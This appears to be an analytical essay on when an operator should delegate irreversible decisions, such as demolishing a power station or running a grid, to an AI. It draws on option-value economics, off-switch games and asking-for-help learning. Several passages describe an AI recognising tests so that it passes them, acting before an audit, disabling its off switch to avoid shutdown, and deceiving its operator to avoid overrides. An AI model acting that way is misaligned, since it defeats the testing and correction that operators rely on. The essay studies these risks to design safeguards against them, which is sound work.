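Testing is less reliable when an AI can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an AI is unsafe, meaning that it would cause a disaster in 1 of every 100 real decisions but behave perfectly in any test it recognises. If it is otherwise safe, the overall chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per decision. If an unsafe AI would never recognise tests, 144,000 clean trials practically rule out that the AI is unsafe. If it would recognise 999 in 1,000, it still has a 24% chance of a clean record, and such a record lowers the chance of disaster only to about 2.4 in 100,000 per decision, slightly above the break-even limit. If it would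 recognise every test, a clean record is no evidence of safety and the chance stays at 1 in 10,000.

More trials of the same kind wouldn't help with that last AI, but better ones might. Kaur shows that the value of a test depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to it. Suppose a skilled team of attackers can make an unsafe model misbehave in nine campaigns out of ten, and a safe one in only one out of ten. A single failed campaign is then about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 ordinary questions that test for a one-in-1,000 harm and never find it. To know their success rate, the attackers have to practise on a model that they know is unsafe. If the real target is better at recognising tests than the practice model, the attackers will overestimate how much evidence of safety a failed campaign provides.

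### Measuring human failures

The operator's chance of causing a disaster is no easier to measure. Confirming the 1 in 10,000 figure from the earlier example would require records of about 30,000 emergencies without a disaster. An operator who has handled ten emergencies safely can show only that her failure rate is probably below 26%. If 1,000 operators had the same record, the upper limit on their overall failure rate would be about 3 in 10,000, but only if the operators and their emergencies were similar enough to pool.

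Simulators don't fully solve this, because operators usually know when they are in a drill and may behave differently in a real emergency. An AI could also be tested on 144,000 simulated failures, which is more than any crew could sit through. For emergencies that a simulator reproduces well, the AI's failure rate may therefore be better measured than the crew's.

The human record also has advantages. It comes from real emergencies, and because operators differ, others won't necessarily make one person's strange mistake. Copies of the same AI share their faults, so if 100 grids use it, one unfamiliar situation could bring them all down on the same day. Even a perfectly measured failure rate per decision doesn't show this risk of simultaneous failure.

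## The value of waiting before an irreversible decision

An operator who can't get good evidence about a decision today may be able to get it in six months. If one of her options would permanently rule out the others, she has a reason to wait for that evidence, even if she doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made it about a motorway around Paris that would permanently destroy public forest. Planners who keep the forest can still build the road later. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average values choose the irreversible option too often, even if they care only about the average outcome.

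### A worked example

Suppose the grid operator is deciding whether to demolish an old power station and sell the site. There is a 90% chance that the region will never need the station again, in which case demolition gains 10 million dollars. There is a 10% chance that the region will need it, in which case demolition loses 60 million. Demolishing now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

Demolishing now has a higher expected benefit than never demolishing, which is worth nothing. But this comparison goes wrong because it leaves out the option of keeping the station for now and deciding later. Suppose a study of future demand would settle the question in six months, and the delay would cost 1 million. The operator would then demolish only if the region didn't need the station, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 million.

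Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use a definition due to Hanemann: the value of waiting when information will arrive, minus the value of waiting when it won't. If the operator waited and learned nothing, she would demolish the station anyway and get 3 − 1, or 2. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 2, or 6. If U is what the action turns out to be worth and E means the average, it equals

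E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = 9 − 3 = 6.

The cost of waiting cancels out. The result can't be negative, because somebody who receives information can always ignore it.

Fisher and Hanemann apply the definition to a partly hypothetical case, a remote tract in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefits of developing the tract at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at $0.8 billion. The option value is still $328 million, so developing the land now is justified only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

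Quasi-option value rises only up to a limit as the bad outcome gets worse. If demolishing a station that the region needs would lose 600 million, demolishing now is worth −51 million. The operator wouldn't do it without the study, so waiting uninformed is worth −1 million and the quasi-option value is 9 million. It stays at 9 million for any larger loss. If an operator already wouldn't act on what she knows, more information can help her only by showing that the action is safe.

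### What quasi-option value is not

Quasi-option value leaves out the cost of delay, so it differs from the net gain from waiting. Dixit and Pindyck, who compared investment projects to financial options, defined an option value that is closer to that gain. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains that their measure is the best result when one can act now or later, with learning, minus the best result when one must act now or never. With a loss of 60 million, that is 8 − 3, or 5 million. The quasi-option value is 6 million because it doesn't subtract the 1 million that the delay costs.

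The difference matters when waiting is expensive. If the delay cost 7 million, waiting for the study would be worth only 2 million, so the operator should demolish now, which is worth 3 million. The quasi-option value would still be 6 million, but the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that the economist Freeman confuses quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility alone is no reason to reject an action. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which the planner still weighs against the costs.

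Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that nobody should estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to a correct analysis. An operator who has already valued waiting at 8 has counted the benefit of learning, so adding another 6 would count that benefit twice.

Environmental economists also use "option value", without the "quasi", for a different concept, which Zhao's lecture slides describe as a risk premium. It is the difference between what people would pay in advance to keep access to something, such as a park, and the average benefit they expect from it. It can be negative, depends on people's attitudes to risk, and involves no learning. The operator in the example does better to wait even though she is neutral towards risk throughout, so her gain from waiting is not this premium.

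People seem to understand the basic idea. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory test that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information choose less irreversible positions.

### When better information means less caution

The operator either demolishes the station or doesn't. In an all-or-nothing choice like this, the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that it can do so when people choose how much to do.

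In Epstein's model, a person chooses an amount x now, receives some information, and then chooses again. Let ξ be the probabilities she holds after receiving the information, and let J(x, ξ) be the best expected result she can then achieve. The slope J_x is the amount that a little more x today would add to that result. Suppose one source of information is better than another, in the sense that nobody could do worse by using it. Epstein looks at J_x at the x that is best with the better source:

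- If J_x is convex in ξ, the better source makes the best x at least as high.
- If J_x is concave in ξ, it makes the best x at least as low.
- If J_x is neither, the best x can move either way.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not back again. Here x is the farmland left intact, and J_x is the larger of zero and a straight-line function of ξ. This makes J_x convex in ξ, so a planner who expects better information keeps more farmland.

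Saving is different because expecting new information can lead a person to spend more now, even though spending is irreversible. If she will soon learn more about the return on her investments, she has a reason to save more, so that she can take advantage of a good return. But she also has less need to worry about the future, which is a reason to spend more. Epstein finds that the reason to spend more is stronger when the person's relative risk aversion is above 1.

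Suppose a saver has a risk aversion of 2 and an investment is equally likely to halve or double her money. With no interest on earlier savings and equal weight on all periods, she spends 32.1% of her wealth immediately if she must invest without knowing the return, and 32.4% if she will learn it first. With a risk aversion of 0.5, learning the return first lowers the share from 32.0% to 31.4%. The effects are small but go in opposite directions. Like the more risk-averse saver, a hydroelectric operator who expects a better forecast next month might release more water today, because she needs a smaller reserve against a bad guess.

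A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that more caution is the right response in a wider range of problems than economists had thought, but that this does not hold when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

### An aligned AI would also wait

Now suppose that an AI can study the region's data immediately, and that it reaches the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the region will need the station. With the original loss of 60 million, letting the AI decide today is worth

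0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 60 = 8.25.

That is slightly better than the 8 from waiting for the study. If the loss is 600 million, the AI's decision is worth 5.55, while waiting is still worth 8, because an operator who waits never demolishes a station that the region needs. The two options are worth the same when the loss is 110 million.

In this comparison the operator can wait but the AI must decide today, so it doesn't show that the decision should be kept from the AI when a mistake would be catastrophic. Suppose instead that the AI shares the operator's aims, knows how often it is wrong, and can order the study itself. If the data look favourable, there is a 99.4% chance that the region doesn't need the station. With a possible loss of 600 million, demolishing at once is worth 6.45 million and waiting is worth 8.94 million, so the AI waits. If the data look unfavourable, there is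 still a 32% chance that demolition would be right, and the AI also waits. It always orders the study and gets the same 8 million as the operator.

When the loss is 60 million, the AI does better than she would. It demolishes the station if the data look favourable and orders the study if they don't. This policy is worth 8.56. If the possible loss exceeds 172 million, the AI waits in both cases.

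The value of waiting is therefore a reason to delay the decision, whoever makes it. It is a reason to have a human decide only if something else is also true, for example that the AI gives too little weight to what the operator will learn, that the missing information concerns human values or the AI itself, or that the operator cannot take back authority once she has given it away.

### An AI that gives too little weight to later learning

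With a possible loss of 600 million and favourable data, the study saves 3.49 million on average by catching the cases in which the AI is wrong. An AI that treated the six-month delay as costing 4 million instead of 1 million would skip the study, demolishing the station at once if the data were favourable and dropping the project if they were unfavourable. The operator would get 5.55 million from this AI instead of 8 million.

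Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that AI systems may avoid learning for deeper reasons. Under a theorem published by Good in 1967, free information never lowers the expected result of a decision if the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts both assumptions. Developers might want an AI to pay special attention to the worst case, or to refuse to give exact probabilities when it has little evidence. Under some decision theories that allow this, an agent sometimes prefers not to learn. For example, an agent that focuses on the worst case may give a lot of weight to the risk that new evidence will mislead it. Making an AI more cautious in one sense could therefore make it less willing to wait for information.

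Neth also points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, so an advanced AI should expect to make some mistakes. If it assigns any positive probability to updating wrongly, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information.

The weakness of this argument is that the decision it relies on may be unusual. In the power station example, with a loss of 600 million and favourable data, demolishing at once would be better only if the AI expected to misread the study more than about 19% of the time. The argument also applies to people, who can't update exactly either. A referee raised a different objection, that developers could avoid building AI systems with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth replies that many people have those attitudes and may want an AI to share them.

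An AI's being too eager to act does not by itself mean that the operator should take its advice and decide for herself. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, study a principal who must choose when to take an irreversible step, with advice from an agent who knows more. In their main model, the value of the project moves randomly, and the best time to invest is when that value reaches the cost multiplied by β/(β − 1), where β depends on interest rates, growth and volatility. If β is 2, the principal should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. A slightly too eager agent, who behaves as if the cost were 10% lower, would still wait until the project is worth 1.8 times its actual cost.

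In their simpler example, the best time to act is equally likely to be any moment between 1 and 2. The loss is the square of the timing error, and the agent wants to act one eighth of a unit too early or too late. The expected losses are as follows.

| Agent's bias | Principal decides after advice | Agent decides | Authority changes hands at a set time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | 0.0365 | 0.0156 | 0.0130 |
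| Too late | 0.0130 | 0.0156 | 0.0130 |

The principal should keep the decision if the agent prefers to act later than she does. By the time it recommends acting, her best moment has passed, so she does best to act at once. The agent knows this and has no reason to mislead her. If the agent instead prefers to act earlier than she does, she will respond to an honest recommendation by waiting a little longer. This gives the agent a reason to mislead her, so its advice is coarse, as in the standard model, and she does better to delegate as long as the bias is small.

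When the agent is eager, the principal does best to keep authority until time 1.125 and then hand it to the agent. An operator worried about a slightly impatient AI could therefore impose a minimum waiting period and let the AI decide afterwards.

These results assume that the principal knows the bias and that acting too early is no worse than acting too late. If demolishing too early could cause a catastrophe, she should tolerate less eagerness, as she did with the AI biased towards danger in the LINEX example.

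### Learning about human values and about the AI

Sometimes the missing information is about what people will want in the future. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve the natural environment. People may come to value a forest more than they do now, and if it has been cut down, they can no longer choose to keep it.

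This seems to favour human control, since people are the best source of information about their own values, but an AI could also wait, ask people what they want, and act on the answer. Human control helps if the AI is likely to misunderstand the answer or influence it. Neth mentions the worry that an AI trained to satisfy people's preferences would have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. If it did, an operator who waited a year to learn what the public wanted would learn what the AI had persuaded it to want. People can also be wrong about what they will value later, so human control reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

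The case for a human decider is stronger when the missing information concerns the AI. Suppose an audit next month will show whether the AI has an aim that its developers didn't intend. An aligned AI would wait for the result and step aside if the audit went badly, but a misaligned AI would have no such reason to wait and might act first. The operator can't rely on the AI to act on the result, because the audit matters most in the case where the AI wouldn't respond to it. She should therefore keep at least the irreversible decisions for herself until she has the result.

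That argument depends on the audit being informative. Quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, according to an OECD chapter on cost–benefit analysis. If the AI recognises every test, an operator who waits for more results of the same kind loses the benefits of acting sooner and learns nothing.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the operator can learn about the AI without delegating to it. In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information gained through separate research and information gained only by going ahead. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. The case for some action is stronger when acting is the only way to get the information. An operator likewise has a reason to delegate something to an AI if that is the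 only way to learn how it behaves when in charge.

### Handing over authority as an irreversible act

Delegation can itself be the irreversible decision. Suppose an AI would run the grid for ten years. It has a 95% chance of being sound, in which case it would gain 1 million dollars a year compared with human control, and a 5% chance of being faulty, in which case it would lose 10 million a year. An audit will reveal after one year whether it is sound.

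| Arrangement | Expected value, in millions |
|---|---|
| Permanent handover today | 4.5 |
| Handover after a clean audit | 8.55 |
| Handover today, which the operator can reverse after the audit | 9.0 |

The operator should wait for the audit if the handover is permanent, but delegate today if she can take authority back, because a faulty AI could then cause losses for only one year. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports human authority here only to the extent that delegation is hard to undo.

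Handing control of a power grid to an AI might be irreversible because the operator may have dismissed the staff who knew how to run the grid, or those who remain may have lost the skill. The AI may also resist being shut down. Neth describes the standard worry that a system trained to maximise a fixed reward can often do so only if nobody switches it off, which gives it an incentive to disable the switch. That argument has critics, and most current systems couldn't stop an operator from disconnecting them from a control room. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that, in theory, even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown when it knows things the human doesn't.

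Taking authority back also doesn't undo what the AI has already done with it. If a faulty AI would lose the whole 100 million in its first year, the reversible handover is worth 4.5, no more than the permanent one. An operator who relies on being able to reverse the handover therefore needs to know that the AI couldn't do most of its damage before she noticed.

If the audit requires observing the AI in charge, she can permanently hand over a tenth of the grid, learn from it for a year, and hand over the rest only if the AI is sound. That is worth 8.1, almost as much as waiting for an independent audit and much more than handing over everything at once. But it assumes that a tenth of the grid reveals everything she needs to know. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about land, where the right amount of early development depends on how much information each additional piece provides. An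 AI that behaves well with a tenth of the grid might behave differently when it controls all of it.

### When delay is the irreversible choice

In the earlier examples, the operator could still act after waiting. On the overloaded grid, however, the transformer burned out while she checked the AI's recommendation. Waiting was the irreversible choice, so the argument for preserving options favoured acting at once.

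Environmental policy can also involve irreversible losses whether a government acts or waits. Restrictions on pollution can prevent irreparable damage, but they may also require spending that can't be recovered. The Precautionary Principle addresses the risk that a government waiting for certainty will lose the chance to prevent the damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

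In the power station example, with a possible loss of 600 million, waiting was worth 8 million and letting the AI decide at once was worth 5.55 million. Now suppose the study might finish too late for the station to be demolished, and that the operator would then miss only the gain of 10 million. Waiting is still better unless the chance of this is above 27%.

The limit is much lower if acting too late is also catastrophic. Suppose the station is structurally unsound, so that failing to demolish it when that is the right choice also loses 600 million. The AI's decision is now worth −21.45, because both of its potential mistakes are catastrophic. Waiting is still worth 8 if the operator is sure to be in time, but it becomes worse than the AI's decision once the chance of being too late exceeds about 5%.

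A faster AI may also be able to use a delay that is too short to help a human. On the overloaded grid, an AI that can reread every sensor in ten seconds can wait for the new readings and still save the transformer.

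## AI designed to ask a human before risky acts

An operator can choose a middle course between taking an AI's advice and giving it complete freedom. She can let it decide by itself most of the time but require it to leave the decision to her when its next act might cause a catastrophe. On the grid, the AI would disconnect and reconnect customers freely but call the operator before doing anything that could destroy equipment. She would get most of the benefit of its speed and knowledge but would depend on it to recognize when to call.

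### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would have a reason to leave a decision to a human. Their AI tries to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can either act at once, tell her its plan and wait for her to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. She knows what the action is worth to her, and switching off is worth zero.

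The old power station fits this game if the operator already knows whether the region will need it and the AI doesn't. As before, demolishing it at once has a 90% chance of gaining 10 million dollars and a 10% chance of losing 60 million, so the expected value is 3 million. An operator who never errs would allow the demolition only if the region won't need the station, so asking her first raises the expected value to 9 million. The gain of 6 million equals the quasi-option value of the study in the earlier example, because her answer gives the AI the same information.

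Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a faultless human, asking is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for the human. The AI does not have to be built to respect the off switch, because the human's decision to press it is evidence that the action would have harmed her.

Now suppose the operator gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases, whether the demolition is good or bad. Asking is then worth

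0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 60 = 9 − 15e,

which beats demolishing at once as long as e is below 0.4. If the possible loss is 600 million, demolishing at once is worth −51 million and asking is worth 9 − 69e. Once e exceeds about 0.13, the AI does best to leave the station alone and not ask.

| Operator's error rate | Asking, possible loss of 60 | Best option | Asking, possible loss of 600 | Best option |
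|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.25 | Ask | 5.55 | Ask |
| 20% | 6.0 | Ask | −4.8 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 1.5 | Demolish | −25.5 | Do nothing |

A larger possible loss can therefore make doing nothing better than asking a human, because she may mistakenly approve a bad demolition. A mistaken refusal never costs more than 10 million. If she refused 30% of the good demolitions but approved only 5% of the bad ones, asking would still be worth 3.3 million with a possible loss of 600 million. These comparisons assume that doing nothing is safe, which it isn't on an overloaded grid.

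It also assumes that she errs as often when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, the human allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means poorer judgment. If β is 20, the operator allows a demolition worth 10 million 62% of the time, one that loses 60 million 5% of the time, and one that loses 600 million almost never. Asking is then worth 5.3 million with the smaller possible loss and 5.6 million with the larger one, so the AI should ask in both cases.

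That seems plausible for dangers the operator can see, but not for dangers she doesn't understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, and higher stakes wouldn't improve the child's judgment.

### Confidence and the reason to ask

The AI's own confidence matters as much as the human's reliability. If the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking is

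σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is the loss the AI would expect if she overruled it at random. When σ² is small, the first term is small too, so an AI that expects her to make mistakes will not ask.

This is a problem if the AI is overconfident. Suppose the operator errs 5% of the time, and the true chance that demolition loses 600 million is one in ten, but the AI estimates it at one in 10,000. The AI expects 9.94 million from demolishing at once and 9.50 million from asking, so it demolishes the station. At the true odds, the expected value of demolishing is −51 million and that of asking is 5.55 million.

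Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If developers make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it asks more often, it becomes less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

### Why trial and error fails

In the off-switch game, the AI makes one decision and has some idea of the odds that it will turn out badly, but an AI that runs a power grid makes many decisions and has to learn which of them are dangerous. Most learning algorithms try every kind of action to see what works, and researchers count them as successful if the average loss per decision falls to zero.

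That standard allows many mistakes. An algorithm that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million has cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the algorithm has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of avoiding one in its first 10,000 decisions.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't safely find out by trying one, because the choice can't be undone, so it needs prior knowledge or somebody to ask.

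### Learning when to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. It is scored on its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. This is the product of its chances in each round, so good rounds can't make up for a catastrophic one.

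The agent can learn from the mentor only if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that when the agent reuses the mentor's action from a similar situation, the added risk is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations.

Still, they prove that in general, an agent that asks its mentor in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions spread over 10,000 kinds of situation, and advice about one kind reveals nothing about the others. If it asks about very few kinds, it must guess in nearly all its decisions. If half its guesses are wrong and each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of making all million decisions without causing one is about 4 in a million.

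The agent can do much better if the mentor follows some rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues provide an algorithm for this case. It gives each possible rule a weight, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and shifts weight towards the rules that agree with the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting on a rule, it checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation, and asks if not. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

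As the number of decisions grows, the share in which the agent asks for help approaches zero, and so does the total amount by which its chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds the mentor's. The agent is therefore only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no available mentor is almost always safe.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions change the situations they meet later. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes all the decisions, so an agent that ends up in "Hell" does not meet the standard just by acting as well as possible there.

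How often the agent has to ask depends on how many numbers describe a situation. The proofs give these limits, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million decisions in which it asks, 2024 | The same share, 2025 | Decisions needed before the 2025 share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10²² |

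A grid has far more than ten relevant measurements, so an agent that needed this many answers would make few decisions on its own. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that records of past decisions could improve them greatly. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes a different approach, in which the agent's caution comes from its beliefs about the world. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It keeps enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of its total belief, say 95%, and finds the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It tends to ask its mentor when it thinks the mentor might do much better than this plan, and it always asks when every plan has a worst case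 of zero.

The proofs assume that the true models of the world and the mentor are among those the agent considers. Under this assumption, the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and its chance of asking falls to zero. Unlike Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how often the agent asks along the way.

The main safety result covers any event that has never happened before and that a computer could recognise within set limits of time and memory. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event, even if its designers never thought of it. For every such event, the agent considers a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Past experience can't count against this model, because the event hasn't happened yet. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering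 the model, and either chooses another action or asks a human.

β may have to be very high. Suppose the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1%, and the model with the added catastrophe is 1,000 times less probable. To be 99% sure of avoiding the event, the designers would have to set β at 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make the decisions for a long period could make this easier by raising the probability of the true model. But the calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models.

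The agent also defers to the operator on new actions whether they are good or bad. If a new kind of failure called for a cut that nobody had ever made, the agent would leave it to her, however strong the evidence in favour. Once she had made such a cut without disaster, the agent could rule out the model in which that cut was fatal. It could therefore do more on its own as she tried more things, which is reassuring in ordinary work but not much help in an unprecedented emergency.

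### What developers tell their models

Developers of current AI systems rely partly on written instructions. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and was last updated in October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under a new section on human oversight, models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

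In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. OpenAI also told models, in the October 2025 version of the Spec, to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025).

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mathematical rule for when to ask, but a model following this instruction has to use its judgment. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it relies on judgment because models will meet situations their instructions don't address. Worked examples could show a model when to ask. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in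 difficult cases.

Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". According to its *Alignment* page, Anthropic published a report in October 2026 on unintended actions by its Claude models in evaluations and internal use.

### Recognising the danger and being willing to ask

The break-even formula for delegation can show how much a habit of asking is worth. As before, ε is the chance that the AI chooses a disastrous action, L is the loss, q is the chance that the operator approves it, and A − D is her ordinary gain from delegating. Let s be the share of disastrous actions that the AI asks about first. If questions on ordinary days cost little, she should delegate when

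ε < (A − D) / ((1 − q)(1 − s)L).

With a bias of 0.1, a loss of 1,000 and an operator who always refuses disastrous actions, the limit is about 2 in 100,000 if the AI never asks. It rises to 2 in 10,000 if the AI asks before 90% of disastrous actions, and to 2 in 1,000 if it asks before 99%.

To ask a human about 99% of risky acts, an AI has to notice that they are risky. The guarantee in Plaut and colleagues requires the agent to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and they call detecting unfamiliar situations reliably a major open problem. Some dangerous situations also look familiar. If no sensor shows that a repair crew is working on a power line, an AI about to reconnect the line may see the same readings as on a hundred safe days.

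When asking is costly, the AI also needs accurate estimates of very small risks. Suppose that asking an operator who is always right causes a delay that costs $6,000. The AI should then ask before any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $600 million. If it underestimates such risks by a factor of ten, it will fail to ask in many cases where it should.

The AI must also be willing to ask. In the off-switch game, it asks because it wants what the human wants and thinks she may know better. A misaligned AI that knows she would refuse has no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even the well-meaning AI, if it had another source of information, might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

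Suppose half of the disastrous actions would be honest mistakes, and the AI asks about 99% of those. The other half would come from an aim its developers never intended, and the AI asks about none of those. Then s is 0.495, and the limit on ε rises only from about 2 to about 4 in 100,000. Even if the AI recognized every honest mistake, the limit would hardly rise further. To reduce the remaining risk, the operator needs protection that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, such as a cap on the switches or an approval step that the AI can't skip.

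The theoretical designs assume that the mentor answers in time. The operator of the overloaded grid can't, so the developers have to decide in advance what the AI should do when nobody answers. If it waits, the transformer burns out. If it goes ahead, it has full authority in the fastest emergencies, even when it recognises that its own action might be catastrophic.

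## Escape clauses that move authority in extreme situations

The operator can set a rule in advance that lets one party decide in ordinary conditions and another take over in extreme ones, rather than relying on an AI to ask before risky acts. Economists call this an escape clause and developed much of the theory for central banks.

### A central banker who gives way just enough

Elected governments are tempted to raise inflation to boost output, especially before an election. Workers and businesses expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises without boosting output. A government can avoid this by handing monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, who minds inflation more than the government does. But such a banker does too little in a deep recession.

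Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, restates a solution she first published in 1992. The government appoints a conservative banker but can override or dismiss them if it accepts a penalty, such as lost votes. When conditions are extreme, the banker moves policy toward what the government wants until the government is indifferent between accepting the policy and overriding it.

*Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats, 2007) models an escape clause that lets a government override its central banker. The government does so when half the squared gap between actual inflation and the inflation it wants exceeds the override cost, C. The banker can therefore let inflation differ from the government's preferred rate by at most √(2C) without being overridden.

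Suppose C is 2, so the largest possible gap is two percentage points, and the banker always prefers inflation of 2%. If the government wants 3%, the banker sets 2%. If a crisis makes the government want 6%, the banker sets 4%, because the government would otherwise override the banker and set 6%. The government accepts 4% because it would gain no more than it would lose by overriding, so the override changes the policy without ever being used.

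This works because each side knows what the other wants. Geraats notes that the government might actually have to override a banker who was unsure what it wanted.

### An AI with a costly override

Suppose the grid operator has good instruments and enough time to work out the right cut. But customers are phoning to complain, and under that pressure she would always cut 0.4 gigawatts too little. She knows this on a calm day, so she gives the decision to an AI that ignores the calls. But the AI has its own fault, as it prefers to cut only 90% of the right amount.

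She can override it, but doing so triggers a public inquiry, which is as bad for her as a loss of 0.09. If the loss from a mistake is the square of its size in gigawatts, she will override any cut that is more than 0.3 gigawatts away from the one she wants at that moment.

| Right cut (gigawatts) | Cut the operator wants under pressure | Cut the AI prefers | Cut the AI makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
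| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 19.3 |

When the right cut is between 1 and 7 gigawatts, the AI does what it prefers. Above 7, it gives way just enough to avoid an override. Below 1, the threat of an override makes it cut slightly less than it should. However severe the failure, the AI never gives way completely, because closing a gap of 0.3 gigawatts is never worth an inquiry. Lohmann likewise says that the central bank caves in "not all the way". The bank would give way completely only if overriding it had no drawbacks.

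The override goes unused only if the AI predicts when the operator would use it and would rather make a small concession than lose the decision. A simpler AI would cut 9.0 gigawatts when the right cut was 10, and the operator would have to override it and face the inquiry every time. But an AI with enough foresight to avoid overrides may also be better at deceiving her.

To see how the best override cost depends on extreme losses, suppose that 99% of failures need a cut of 1 gigawatt and 1% need a cut of 10 gigawatts. A mistake of a given size also causes a larger loss in the 10-gigawatt failures, and the first column of the table below shows how many times larger.

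| Cost of a mistake in an extreme failure, relative to an ordinary one | Best override cost | Expected loss at that cost | Expected loss if overriding is free | Expected loss with no override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 100 |

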